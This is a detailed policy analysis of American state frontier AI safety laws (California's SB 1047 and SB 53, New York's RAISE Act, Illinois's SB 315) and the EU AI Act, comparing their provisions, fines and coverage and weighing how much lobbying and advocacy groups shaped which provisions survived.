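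Most of these rules are meant to maintain political control and limit harmful content, not to reduce catastrophic risk, and they exempt research and services that are not offered to the public in China. A Chinese company can therefore train a powerful model without approval. But Chinese developers are regulated too, so American companies are not racing against unregulated rivals. For a chatbot aimed at the public, the Chinese process is more demanding than anything in SB 53, and Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with American ones while subject to it.

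The evidence supports the claim that China is close behind, more strongly than it did in 2024, but it doesn't show that state safety laws will let China overtake the United States. Chinese developers would gain more from better chips, stolen weights or the outputs of American models than from any report an American company has to file.

### What would change under licensing or pre-release approval?

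Heavier rules would strengthen all four claims, some more than others. The strength of the China claim would depend mainly on how long government review took. If a regulator delayed every new model's release by 30 days, American developers would lose about a third of their 93-day lead in public releases. A 90-day delay would eliminate nearly all of it. Developers could still use the model internally during the review, including for research, so their lead in capability would shrink less than their lead in products. A law that required approval before training, as some licensing proposals do, would also slow research.

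State-level approval would make the patchwork of state rules a serious problem rather than a nuisance. If California approved a model and New York refused, the developer would have to withhold it from New York or change it, and California might want to test the changed version again. The slowest state would in effect set the date of any national release. A federal licence would avoid this, which is a good reason for Congress rather than the states to create one.

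Companies would also become more likely to leave. A developer that has to wait months in one state has a reason to release elsewhere first, as Apple did when it delayed its AI features in Europe. If California required a licence to train a model there, wherever the developer planned to sell it, companies would have a reason to move their training to another state. The world's largest AI data centre is already in Tennessee, so moving the computing would be easier than persuading the researchers to follow. Under a national licence, companies would have to move abroad, and few other countries could offer as much computing power.

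Waiting for a regulator to review a model could hurt start-ups more than the paperwork. A company spending $10 million a month would lose $30 million during a three-month review, and it might have no other product to sell. A large developer could keep earning money from its older models. Exempting companies with low revenue would protect most start-ups, but it would also let a well-funded company with few sales release a dangerous model without review. Legislators could instead base the exemption on a model's measured capabilities, which would burden the few start-ups whose models are dangerous enough to need review.

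## Which features of a bill went with survival?

Every frontier AI safety law that an American state has enacted requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents. None requires developers to be able to shut a model down or directly forbids them to release a dangerous one. Third-party audit requirements failed in three bills before Illinois adopted them. The enacted laws assign the main duties based on a developer's revenue, whereas earlier bills used training cost. Their fines are a small fraction of what those bills allowed.

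### What happened to each provision

The table tracks fifteen provisions across the four state bills that reached a governor. A dash means the provision was not in the bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Vetoed | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted |
| Report incidents that have caused harm | Vetoed | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted |
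| Report dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes harm | Vetoed | Enacted, for deception only | Narrowed to deception after passage | Enacted, for deception only |
| Report theft of a model before it causes harm | Vetoed | Removed before passage | Removed after passage | — |
| Whistleblower protection | Vetoed | Enacted, for safety staff only | Removed before passage | Enacted |
| Yearly third-party audit | Vetoed | Removed before passage | Removed before passage | Enacted |
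| Ability to shut a model down | Vetoed | — | — | — |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed | — | Removed after passage | — |
| Damages for harm, in addition to fines | Vetoed | — | — | — |
| New regulator | Reduced to a board before passage, then vetoed | — | Added after passage | — |
| Duties on computing providers | Vetoed | — | — | — |
| Fines above $3 million per violation | Vetoed | Removed before passage | Removed after passage | — |
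| Coverage based on training cost | Vetoed | — | Removed after passage | — |
| Coverage based on revenue | — | Enacted | Added after passage | Enacted |
| State access to the full, unredacted framework | Vetoed | Not in the law | Removed after passage | Not in the law |

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as a whole, so its column cannot show which provisions caused the veto. The California legislature had approved the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duties on computing providers by wide margins.

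Legislators' main objection to SB 1047 was to a powerful new agency. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have set up a state body to oversee the development of large models. By August, only a nine-member board remained, within an existing agency and with the power to approve or reject that agency's rules.

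New York's bill, by contrast, gained a regulator after it had passed. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This is the closest the act comes to requiring a licence, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A developer that operates without filing can be fined $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes. Illinois copied the filing requirement.

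The audit requirement that survived in Illinois's SB 315 derives from ones that failed in SB 1047 and the June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act, but legislators had removed the rules that would have made it most demanding. All three bills require "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Under SB 1047's final text, the auditor would have checked compliance with a section that included the release ban and the duty to take reasonable care, whereas the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. The attorney general could also have read the full audit report under SB 1047 and the RAISE draft, but will see only a redacted one in Illinois.

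The European Union's AI Act only partly fits the American pattern. It requires developers to evaluate models and reduce their risks, but does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. CSIS reports that even the strictest EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties on computing providers. The Commission can still restrict or recall a model on the market, which no American state can do under its frontier law. The EU also covers more kinds of incident. Its Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to fundamental rights.

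### How well the CSIS comparison holds up

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, Anthropic's proposed framework, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises that leading companies made in May 2024. It found four duties in all nine frameworks: to write a safety framework, publish some version of it, assess risks and reduce them. Nearly all nine also called for security measures. The frameworks differed much more on which companies, models and harms they covered.

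The statutes support this, but the four headings group together duties of very different strength. The bill that New York passed in June 2025 required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches reducing risk, and then to do what it described. A company with plainly inadequate safeguards would have violated the New York bill but could comply with SB 53, as long as its framework had promised nothing better. CSIS acknowledges this shift elsewhere in its report, describing the bills as converging on "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations".

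Some of CSIS's details also differ from the legal texts. CSIS gives the usual deadline for incident reports in Illinois as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly set it at 72 hours. It puts SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuned models at 10^25 operations, but the actual figure was 3 × 10^25. Most importantly, CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but the text reproduced by AGORA also covers all other developers of frontier models, with fewer duties.

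Other summaries also need checking. Crowell & Moring says all three states have whistleblower protections, but New York's law has none. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares SB 53 with the June version of New York's bill. It says California gave its Department of Technology broader regulatory authority, but the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

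The chart shows that each bill was stronger in some respects. New York's had the release ban and higher fines, while California's SB 53 had whistleblower protections, public reports on each new model and a wider definition of catastrophic risk. When Governor Hochul replaced New York's text with California's, she removed the ban and most of the fines and added the model reports and the wider definition, but she did not restore the whistleblower protections.

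### Did anything new survive?

Leading developers already published most of what the laws make public. A legal duty can still matter where practice is poor. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. A law that requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks will expose weak practices, but it does not require companies to improve them.

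A few provisions did go beyond existing practice, but most of them survived in a form that keeps the disclosures from the public. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that SB 53 would make companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer was doing. The signed law only requires companies to send confidential summaries to the state. Illinois's audits are the clearest exception, since companies must publish a redacted copy of each report.

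The enacted laws kept incident reporting but made it much less useful. Under SB 1047, a company that found its model had been stolen, or that the controls against modifying it had failed, would have had to report the incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under the enacted laws, the company usually doesn't have to report such an incident until someone has been hurt.

Small differences in wording may also matter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks. The lists of topics are the same, but California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York asks for a description "in detail" of how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general therefore has a better argument against a framework of a few vague sentences.

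### Who has to comply?

The change from training cost to revenue determines whether some companies have serious duties. Suppose a developer spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, had revenue of $200 million last year, and offers the model in California, New York and the EU.

| Law | Is the developer covered? | Main duties | Maximum first fine |
|---|---|---|---|
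| SB 1047 | Fully: over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety framework, testing, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports, no release if the risk is unreasonable | $15 million, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Fully, by the same two measures | Safety framework, safeguards, incident reports, no release if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million |
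| SB 53 | In the lower tier, because its revenue is below $500 million | Short report on each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | None |
| EU AI Act | In the upper tier, at 30 times the threshold | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, document it | €15 million |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer too small to count as "large" must tell the public which languages its model supports, but not how it would stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen. It breaks the law if it fails to report an incident, but the attorney general can fine only large developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The final New York law treats smaller developers in much the same way, but doesn't give their employees that protection.

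In the EU, the company's revenue can affect its maximum fine but not its duties. Three per cent of its turnover would be $6 million, so the higher fixed limit of €15 million applies.

The American test includes affiliates' revenue, so the company would have the full duties if a larger corporation controlled it. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if the company's revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. AI companies can grow that fast, and they can release several models in a year.

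A revenue test can be stricter than a training-cost test. Suppose computing gets cheaper and a company with $20 billion in revenue trains the same model for $80 million. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would not have covered that model, because it cost less than $100 million, but SB 53 would apply in full. The two tests identify expensive projects and rich companies, but they don't measure what a model can do.

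The difference will grow as more companies pass the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even if that happens, a revenue test can keep the number of companies with the main duties small. The federal draft of June 2026 went further by adding a revenue threshold for the lower tier as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

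### How much smaller did the fines become?

A much larger developer might have $20 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with $500 million of computing. The table shows the most that developer could pay for a first violation, and the last column shows how long it would take to earn that much at about $55 million a day.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum first fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
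| SB 1047 | 10% of $500 million | $50 million | 22 hours |
| RAISE Act as introduced in March 2025 | 5% of $500 million | $25 million | 11 hours |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Fixed limit | $10 million | 4 hours |
| RAISE Act, final version | Fixed limit | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 11 days |

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 have the same limit of $1 million for a first violation as New York's final law.

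The later laws made fines much smaller but also easier to incur. SB 1047 allowed the $50 million fine only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If this company had merely failed to publish its safety framework, the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply but could not have fined it under that clause. Under SB 53, the same failure can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

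Fines can also add up, because the limits apply to each violation. California would need to prove 50 violations to reach SB 1047's $50 million. New York, which allows $3 million for each later violation, would need 18. Neither law specifies whether a framework that is missing for 100 days counts as one violation or many, so companies and attorneys general will probably argue about this in court. The federal draft of June 2026 avoided this problem by allowing fines of up to $1 million a day, which would reach $50 million in 50 days.

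A fixed limit on fines is also hardest on the smallest companies it applies to. A $1 million fine is about 0.17% of annual revenue for a developer with $600 million in revenue, but only 0.005% for the company in the example. The EU avoids this by basing the fine on turnover, and its maximum for the company in the example is 600 times the American one. The Commission has not yet tested that maximum on any developer of a frontier model.

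### What did the successful bills have in common before they passed?

The content of a bill is only part of its history. The table compares how the four bills reached their final form.

| Feature | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert report beforehand | No | Yes, by a group the governor chose | No, but it borrowed SB 53's text | No, but it borrowed SB 53's text |
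| Text copied from another state | No | No | Yes, after passage | Yes, apart from the audits |
| Time from signature to main duties | About three months, with audits a year later | Three months | Just over a year | Almost 18 months |
| Support from a leading developer | Elon Musk, who owns xAI; guarded approval from Anthropic | Anthropic | Comments on drafts | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Governor's role | Made no commitment, then vetoed it | Office joined the talks before the final votes | Signed it on condition of a rewrite, which became law three months later | Signed it unchanged |

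The expert report that Newsom commissioned gave SB 53 a respectable source for its ideas, but its recommendations were a poor predictor of which provisions survived. Legislators removed the audit requirement that California Assembly committee staff had linked to the experts' recommendations. They kept a revenue test, although the experts had warned against thresholds based on company size.

**Copied text.** CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts were quickly changed to resemble it once it had passed. Copied provisions are easier to defend but have less effect on what companies do, because the largest companies already have to obey them in another state. The provisions New York added are therefore the parts of its law most likely to change a company's behaviour.

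A state can copy another state's law and still protect what it adds, as Illinois's SB 315 does with its audit requirement. The law lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, as California does for incident reports, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company could not use a weaker federal standard to avoid an audit unless Congress preempted the law.

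**Delayed start.** SB 53 passed with a delay of only three months, the same as SB 1047 would have had, though other later bills gave companies more time. In Illinois, the duty to file a disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers already had to publish a framework in California, so the extra year matters mainly for the audits.

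Support from one leading developer was not enough to save a bill. Musk endorsed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic backed SB 3261, and neither passed. The Illinois bill that passed had both companies' support. New York's legislature, however, passed the June version of the RAISE Act without the kind of public endorsement that Anthropic later gave SB 53. Developers' support may matter more to governors than to legislators, but the cases are too few to be sure.

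The governor's involvement separates the successful bills from SB 1047 better than any other feature in the table. The governor's office or a state agency helped settle the text of each bill that became law, whereas Newsom had made no commitment to SB 1047. This comparison is partly circular, because a governor is bound to like a text better after helping to settle it. But the governor's involvement does explain when provisions were dropped. The main changes came before the final votes in California and Illinois, while the governor's changes in New York came afterward, when legislators had already shown that they would accept a stricter bill.

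Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office in all three states, including California in 2024, so party control does not explain the different outcomes.

### How far can four bills support a rule?

With only four bills, some features will match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each bill had a given feature, the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would differ from all three that became law one time in eight. The two tables above list twenty features, so on average two or three would separate SB 1047 from the laws by chance alone.

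The three laws are also not independent, which makes the problem worse. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California, so any feature of SB 53 was likely to appear in all three. If the three laws count as one case, a feature assigned by coin toss would differ between them and SB 1047 half the time. The same people also worked on several of the measures. Senator Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU code and California's expert report.

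Some of the dashes in the first table reflect decisions sponsors made before anyone could object. Wiener left the shutdown requirement out of SB 53, and no other sponsor of the three later bills tried to restore it. The claim that shutdown requirements do not survive therefore depends on one veto, and the veto message did not mention them. The duties on computing providers likewise failed only when the whole bill did.

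Release bans failed more consistently than audit requirements. The ban in SB 1047 fell with the veto, Hochul removed New York's after both houses had passed it, and SB 3261, which also contained a ban, never became law. Audits failed three times and succeeded once, but the evidence on them is more mixed than that count suggests, because a requirement that fails one year can pass the next with little change to its wording. California and New York removed audits in 2025, and Illinois adopted them in 2026, when concern about AI's capabilities had grown.

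A bill can also have nearly all the features of the successful ones and still not pass. Massachusetts's S. 2630 uses the revenue test, has no audit requirement and closely follows SB 53, but CSIS still listed it as not approved in June 2026. Most bills fail because the legislature never acts on them, and comparing only the bills that reached a governor leaves out those failures.

The surviving provisions may also have little in common except that they changed what companies do the least. Publishing a framework was easy for companies that already had one, and the revenue test exempted most of those that didn't. If so, a sponsor would learn from the surviving features how to pass a bill, but not how to reduce catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit requirement is the best evidence against this explanation, because no state had required audits before and companies will have to pay for them.

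Michigan's House Bill 4668 would be a better test of these patterns, because it combines features that succeeded with features that failed. Its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican. It requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and yearly audits, but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It covers developers that spent over $100 million on computing in the previous 12 months and over $5 million on a single model. If it became law in that form, it would be the first state frontier law without a revenue test and the first without mandatory incident reports.

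## How much of the outcome was due to lobbying?

Lobbying changed the wording of several frontier AI bills, and in a few cases both the lobbying request and the matching amendment are public. The evidence that lobbying decided which bills became law is much weaker. Legislators and governors made many of the biggest changes in private, so there is less public evidence about the changes that lobbying may have influenced most.

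### Why influence is hard to measure

Lobbyists work mostly with officials who already agree with them. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes lobbyists and friendly members of Congress working as a team. The lobbyists do research and count likely votes, and the members persuade their colleagues. If a company meets a governor who already dislikes a bill, and the governor then vetoes it, the meeting may have changed nothing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a related warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match what a group wanted even if the group hasn't captured the regulator.

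Several causes can produce the same amendment. When a legislator cuts a fine, a trade association may have asked for it, the governor's staff may have insisted on it, and a wavering colleague may have demanded it in exchange for a vote.

An industry can influence a bill without asking for anything. Senator Wiener left liability out of SB 53 before anyone could object to it. A governor may also protect a large industry unprompted because the state depends on its jobs and taxes. Political scientists call this structural power and distinguish it from lobbying.

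People often call all of this "regulatory capture", but definitions differ. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites one that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would make almost every law an example of capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a narrower definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, in which industry influence must lead to an outcome that harms the public interest. Under that definition, a company persuading legislators to correct a drafting mistake would not count as capture.

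### What would count as evidence

The best starting point for attributing a change to lobbying is a dated request from industry followed by matching text in the bill. The evidence is stronger if nobody else wanted the change, and stronger still if someone who took part in the decision confirms that the request was the reason for it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces how a California bill on disclosing AI training data changed after opponents objected to it. They complained of vague definitions and weak protection for trade secrets. Committee amendments then reduced what developers had to publish from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". After further complaints that the bill defined AI too broadly, the Senate limited it to generative AI. This is good evidence of influence but weak evidence of capture, because several groups had raised these objections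 and some of the objections were reasonable.

The printed bills show that New York legislators deleted an audit requirement before the final vote, so the governor's later negotiations cannot have been the reason it was lost. This timing contradicts the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which wrote that New York passed the requirement and then lost it in negotiations under heavy industry influence.

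Official explanations need checking too. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. A legislator who thanks "stakeholders" may likewise have made no changes to the bill for them.

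### How the main changes score

The evidence that lobbying affected the outcome is strongest for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. Anthropic had sent its list of proposed changes three weeks earlier, and Wiener said that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", though not all of them, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

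Two minor changes are especially strong evidence of Anthropic's influence, because few other groups were likely to raise such details. Anthropic had argued that a developer could not describe all its tests in detail before a training run lasting months, and it wanted the bill to stop listing deletion of a model as a remedy. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, says that developers would now have to record specific tests before release instead of before training, and that the bill no longer mentioned deletion. But Wiener did not simply copy Anthropic's list. The same amendments let the state write binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic disliked, and fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

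In the table, "well documented" means there is a dated request, matching text and confirmation from someone involved. "Probable" means there are only some of these, and "alleged" means there is little evidence beyond motive and timing.

| Change | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: August amendments | Anthropic's itemised letter; Wiener's confirmation | Well documented |
| SB 1047: veto | Many requests for a veto; Newsom's reasons overlap with them on two points | Probable as one of several causes |
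| SB 53: exclusions from catastrophic risk; attorney general loses the power to redefine who is covered | Trade associations' July letter; committee staff said late changes addressed opponents' concerns | Well documented |
| SB 53: narrower whistleblower protection | A sponsor said AI companies pressed Wiener's team, but named none | Probable |
| SB 53: no audits; theft of a model reportable only after harm | No request on record | Alleged |
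| RAISE Act: audits and whistleblower protection deleted before passage | A general letter of opposition | Alleged |
| RAISE Act: replacement with California's text | Tech:NYC asked for matching rules; Gounardes described pressure from investors | Probable |
| SB 315: developers may restrict how auditors handle their secrets | Anthropic was the only developer among four named sources of amendments | Probable |
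| SB 315: audits survive | OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill | Probable |
| EU AI Act: risk duties limited to the most capable models | France, Germany and Italy opposed wider duties, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had | Probable |
| EU Code of Practice: weaker external evaluation | Developers objected in general that the drafts went beyond the act | Probable |

Some of the low grades may reflect missing records more than weak influence. The California legislature withheld its correspondence on SB 53. Senator Gounardes could describe the pressure on himself but could not explain why Governor Hochul's office would not change its position.

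Better European evidence may already exist. In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory used a freedom of information request to obtain 134 pages of detailed proposed changes to the AI Act that Meta had sent to EU governments. Anyone with those pages could compare them with the final text clause by clause. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the same group published later, quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach". This is evidence of Meta's opinion of the draft, but not of who weakened the clause on external evaluation.

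The clearest case of a company originating a bill is OpenAI's SB 3444 in Illinois, which never came to a vote.

### What political science has found

Most studies of lobbying cover only one issue or a handful, so their results may be due to chance or to the choice of issue. Leech and colleagues instead selected 98 issues in US national policy at random, conducted more than 300 interviews, and collected data on more than 1,200 organisations. They recorded whether each organisation got all, part or none of what it wanted, both at the end of the Congress being studied and two years later.

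Money had almost no relation to success. The correlations between an organisation's resources and its success were all below 0.1, the level at which resources would account for about 1% of the variation in success. The richer side of an issue won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how wealth was measured.

That comparison has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, because at most 65 issues remained after the study excluded those with no real contest between organised sides. On the measure where the richer side did best, its true chance of winning could have been 60% or more. The study is good evidence against the idea that money reliably buys policy, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage for the richer side.

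*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that 60% of the lobbying campaigns it covers failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy had a very large advantage. In 2000, for example, nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. They had money, public support and no organised opponents, and only two members of the House voted against the bill. It still failed because the Senate had other priorities and the session ran out.

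The researchers found that money mattered so little because when one side mobilises, its rivals usually do too, and because rich groups often ally with poor ones, so both sides have money. The fight over the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the largest technology companies lost to a broad coalition, fits this pattern.

Before 2025 no state had a frontier AI law, so the opponents of California's SB 1047 were defending existing policy, which usually wins. Given these findings, the bill's defeat is less surprising than the three laws that passed.

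The study is a limited guide to these bills because it covers Congress and federal agencies around the year 2000, not state governors. Its categories are also coarse. A company would have got "part" of what it wanted whether it persuaded legislators to cut a fine by 90% or to make a minor change in a definition. Money may also matter more in deciding which issues come up at all. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute noted that money assures a group a place in Washington politics, while the concerns of the poor are missing from the agenda.

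In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that managers get their way through lobbying skill and legislators' deference to their expertise, not through donations. Both work best when voters aren't paying attention. As the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), puts it, "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

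Much of the record on frontier bills fits the idea that lobbying has more influence when the public is paying less attention. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in public and New York's passed a release ban, but SB 53 lost its audit requirement in a committee that reviews costs, and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act in private talks. The veto of SB 1047 fits less well, because the bill had been in the news for months. Press coverage may not be enough to counter lobbying, though, if most voters support safety rules but few will punish a politician over them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development.

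Illinois does not fit the simplest form of the theory either, because the bill kept its audits even though it passed within two weeks of its announcement, leaving little time for public attention. A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021), helps explain why. It argues that business has become more divided and that governments can play companies off against one another. British banks, for example, stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis once each faced different costs from reform. In Illinois, the trade associations opposed the audits while the two best-known developers supported the bill.

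### What research on AI policy adds

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. Agenda-setting means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China. The experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in 9.

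Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. The interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law, and they offer informed opinions about how industry influences policy, not measurements of how much.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The count depends on what journalists chose to report and cannot show whether a tactic worked.

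Tran and colleagues tested more directly whether companies might gain control of regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. This counts against the idea that public comments alone give industry control. The finding reveals little about private meetings, and none of the state frontier laws came from this kind of federal process.

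### How well do other causes explain the changes?

Some early provisions were badly drafted, including the perjury clause and the rules on fine-tuned models in California's SB 1047. Such faults explain why legislators clarified or narrowed some duties, but not why New York cut its maximum fines by 90% or why both states stopped requiring early reports of stolen models, since neither provision was hard to understand.

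**The governors' own views.** Newsom's veto message objected mainly that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model and covered only the largest ones. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later, so neither can have been a firm condition. The larger differences were that SB 53 placed less of a burden on developers and had the support of a leading one, so Newsom probably cared more about those than his message suggested. He could have reached that position with or without lobbyists.

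Newsom's ambition could have pushed him either way. In January 2026 he called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and boasted that New York had followed California, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Signing a law that other states copy is good for a governor's national reputation, and so is avoiding a fight with the state's most valuable industry. The expert group he appointed gave him another reason to sign. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office described SB 53 as enacting that group's recommendations, which explain the bill's focus on disclosure at least as well as lobbying does.

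Many critics doubted that a state could judge national security risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Even Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that these matters "might be best handled at the federal level", although it did not expect Congress to act in time. This may explain why SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. Anthropic had wanted a similar exclusion for military and intelligence operations in SB 1047, and the trade associations asked for one again in 2025. But all three states kept weapons and cyberattacks central to their laws, so doubts about the states' competence cannot explain much else.

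Some of the SB 1047 amendments responded to open-source and academic critics with no profits at stake. Calvin lists a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that officials could never lower, and a rule that developers would count only their own fine-tuning, not work done before they downloaded the model. Companies also wanted a higher minimum, so that change had support from several groups.

If growing AI capabilities drove the outcome, laws should have become stricter over time. That fits Illinois in 2026, but California's SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, even though models had improved in the year between them.

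The timetable also affected the outcome in Europe. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI to the act late and chose a code of practice because formal technical standards would have taken too long. Developers therefore got a second round of lobbying partly because time was short.

### Are safety groups a lobby too?

Advocacy groups lobbied too, and their role is easier to document than the industry's. They officially sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Calvin explained the amendments on behalf of one of these groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was a lawyer. He later worked for another, Encode. The Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, was also named as a source of amendments in Illinois. Some of the groups share philanthropic funders, and Anthropic finances a political network that favours regulation.

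Money from people interested in AI policy also reaches the press. The San Francisco Public Press disclosed that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported its reporting on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The newspaper uncovered much of what is known about both laws, and the grant does not make its reporting wrong. But most of its mistakes exaggerated how weak the laws had become.

Under the broad definition of capture, safety groups have captured frontier AI policy as much as any company has. Under the narrower one, a critic would have to show that the laws harm the public, which is difficult because they mostly require companies to publish plans and follow them. Safety groups also lost many of the provisions they wanted most. Still, donors who fear catastrophe can have mistaken priorities, and nonprofits have no more right than companies to influence a bill in private.

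### Did leading developers want to burden their rivals?

In the oldest theory of capture, established companies support strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. If Anthropic supported safety bills for this reason, the bills would be expected to cover small competitors. They mostly did not, because the revenue test in the state laws exempts small companies from the main duties. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while largely exempting smaller ones. It had also asked the legislature to let officials raise the bill's threshold to cover fewer models, a request that a company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to make.

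Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist said policy barriers were irrelevant to an industry with "billion-dollar training runs" because computing costs already keep newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because companies could capture it, but acknowledges that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

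A milder, more convincing version of the charge came from a former congressional staffer, who told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to do it too. Anthropic came close to saying this in 2024, when it complained that some companies had no safety framework and others had been vague about theirs. The affected competitors are large companies such as Meta and xAI, for which writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model. Anthropic gains something, but the public also benefits if a careless developer has to improve.

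Anthropic might also support light rules to prevent stricter ones. In 2024 it warned that disclosure alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", with only public disapproval to deter them, but it then endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Its October 2026 draft for Congress is better evidence of this motive, because it would have made the government go to court before blocking a model. But Anthropic also backed SB 3261 in Illinois, which would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases and required audits, and a company trying to keep rules light would be unlikely to support that. Its motives probably differ from one bill to the next.

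### Where lobbying made the difference

Safety groups' influence on whether these bills existed is well documented. Without sponsors to help draft and promote SB 1047 and SB 53, California would probably have had no frontier bill for the industry to weaken, and New York and Illinois would have had no law to copy. Companies' influence on particular clauses is also well documented in California, where their letters can be compared with the amendments.

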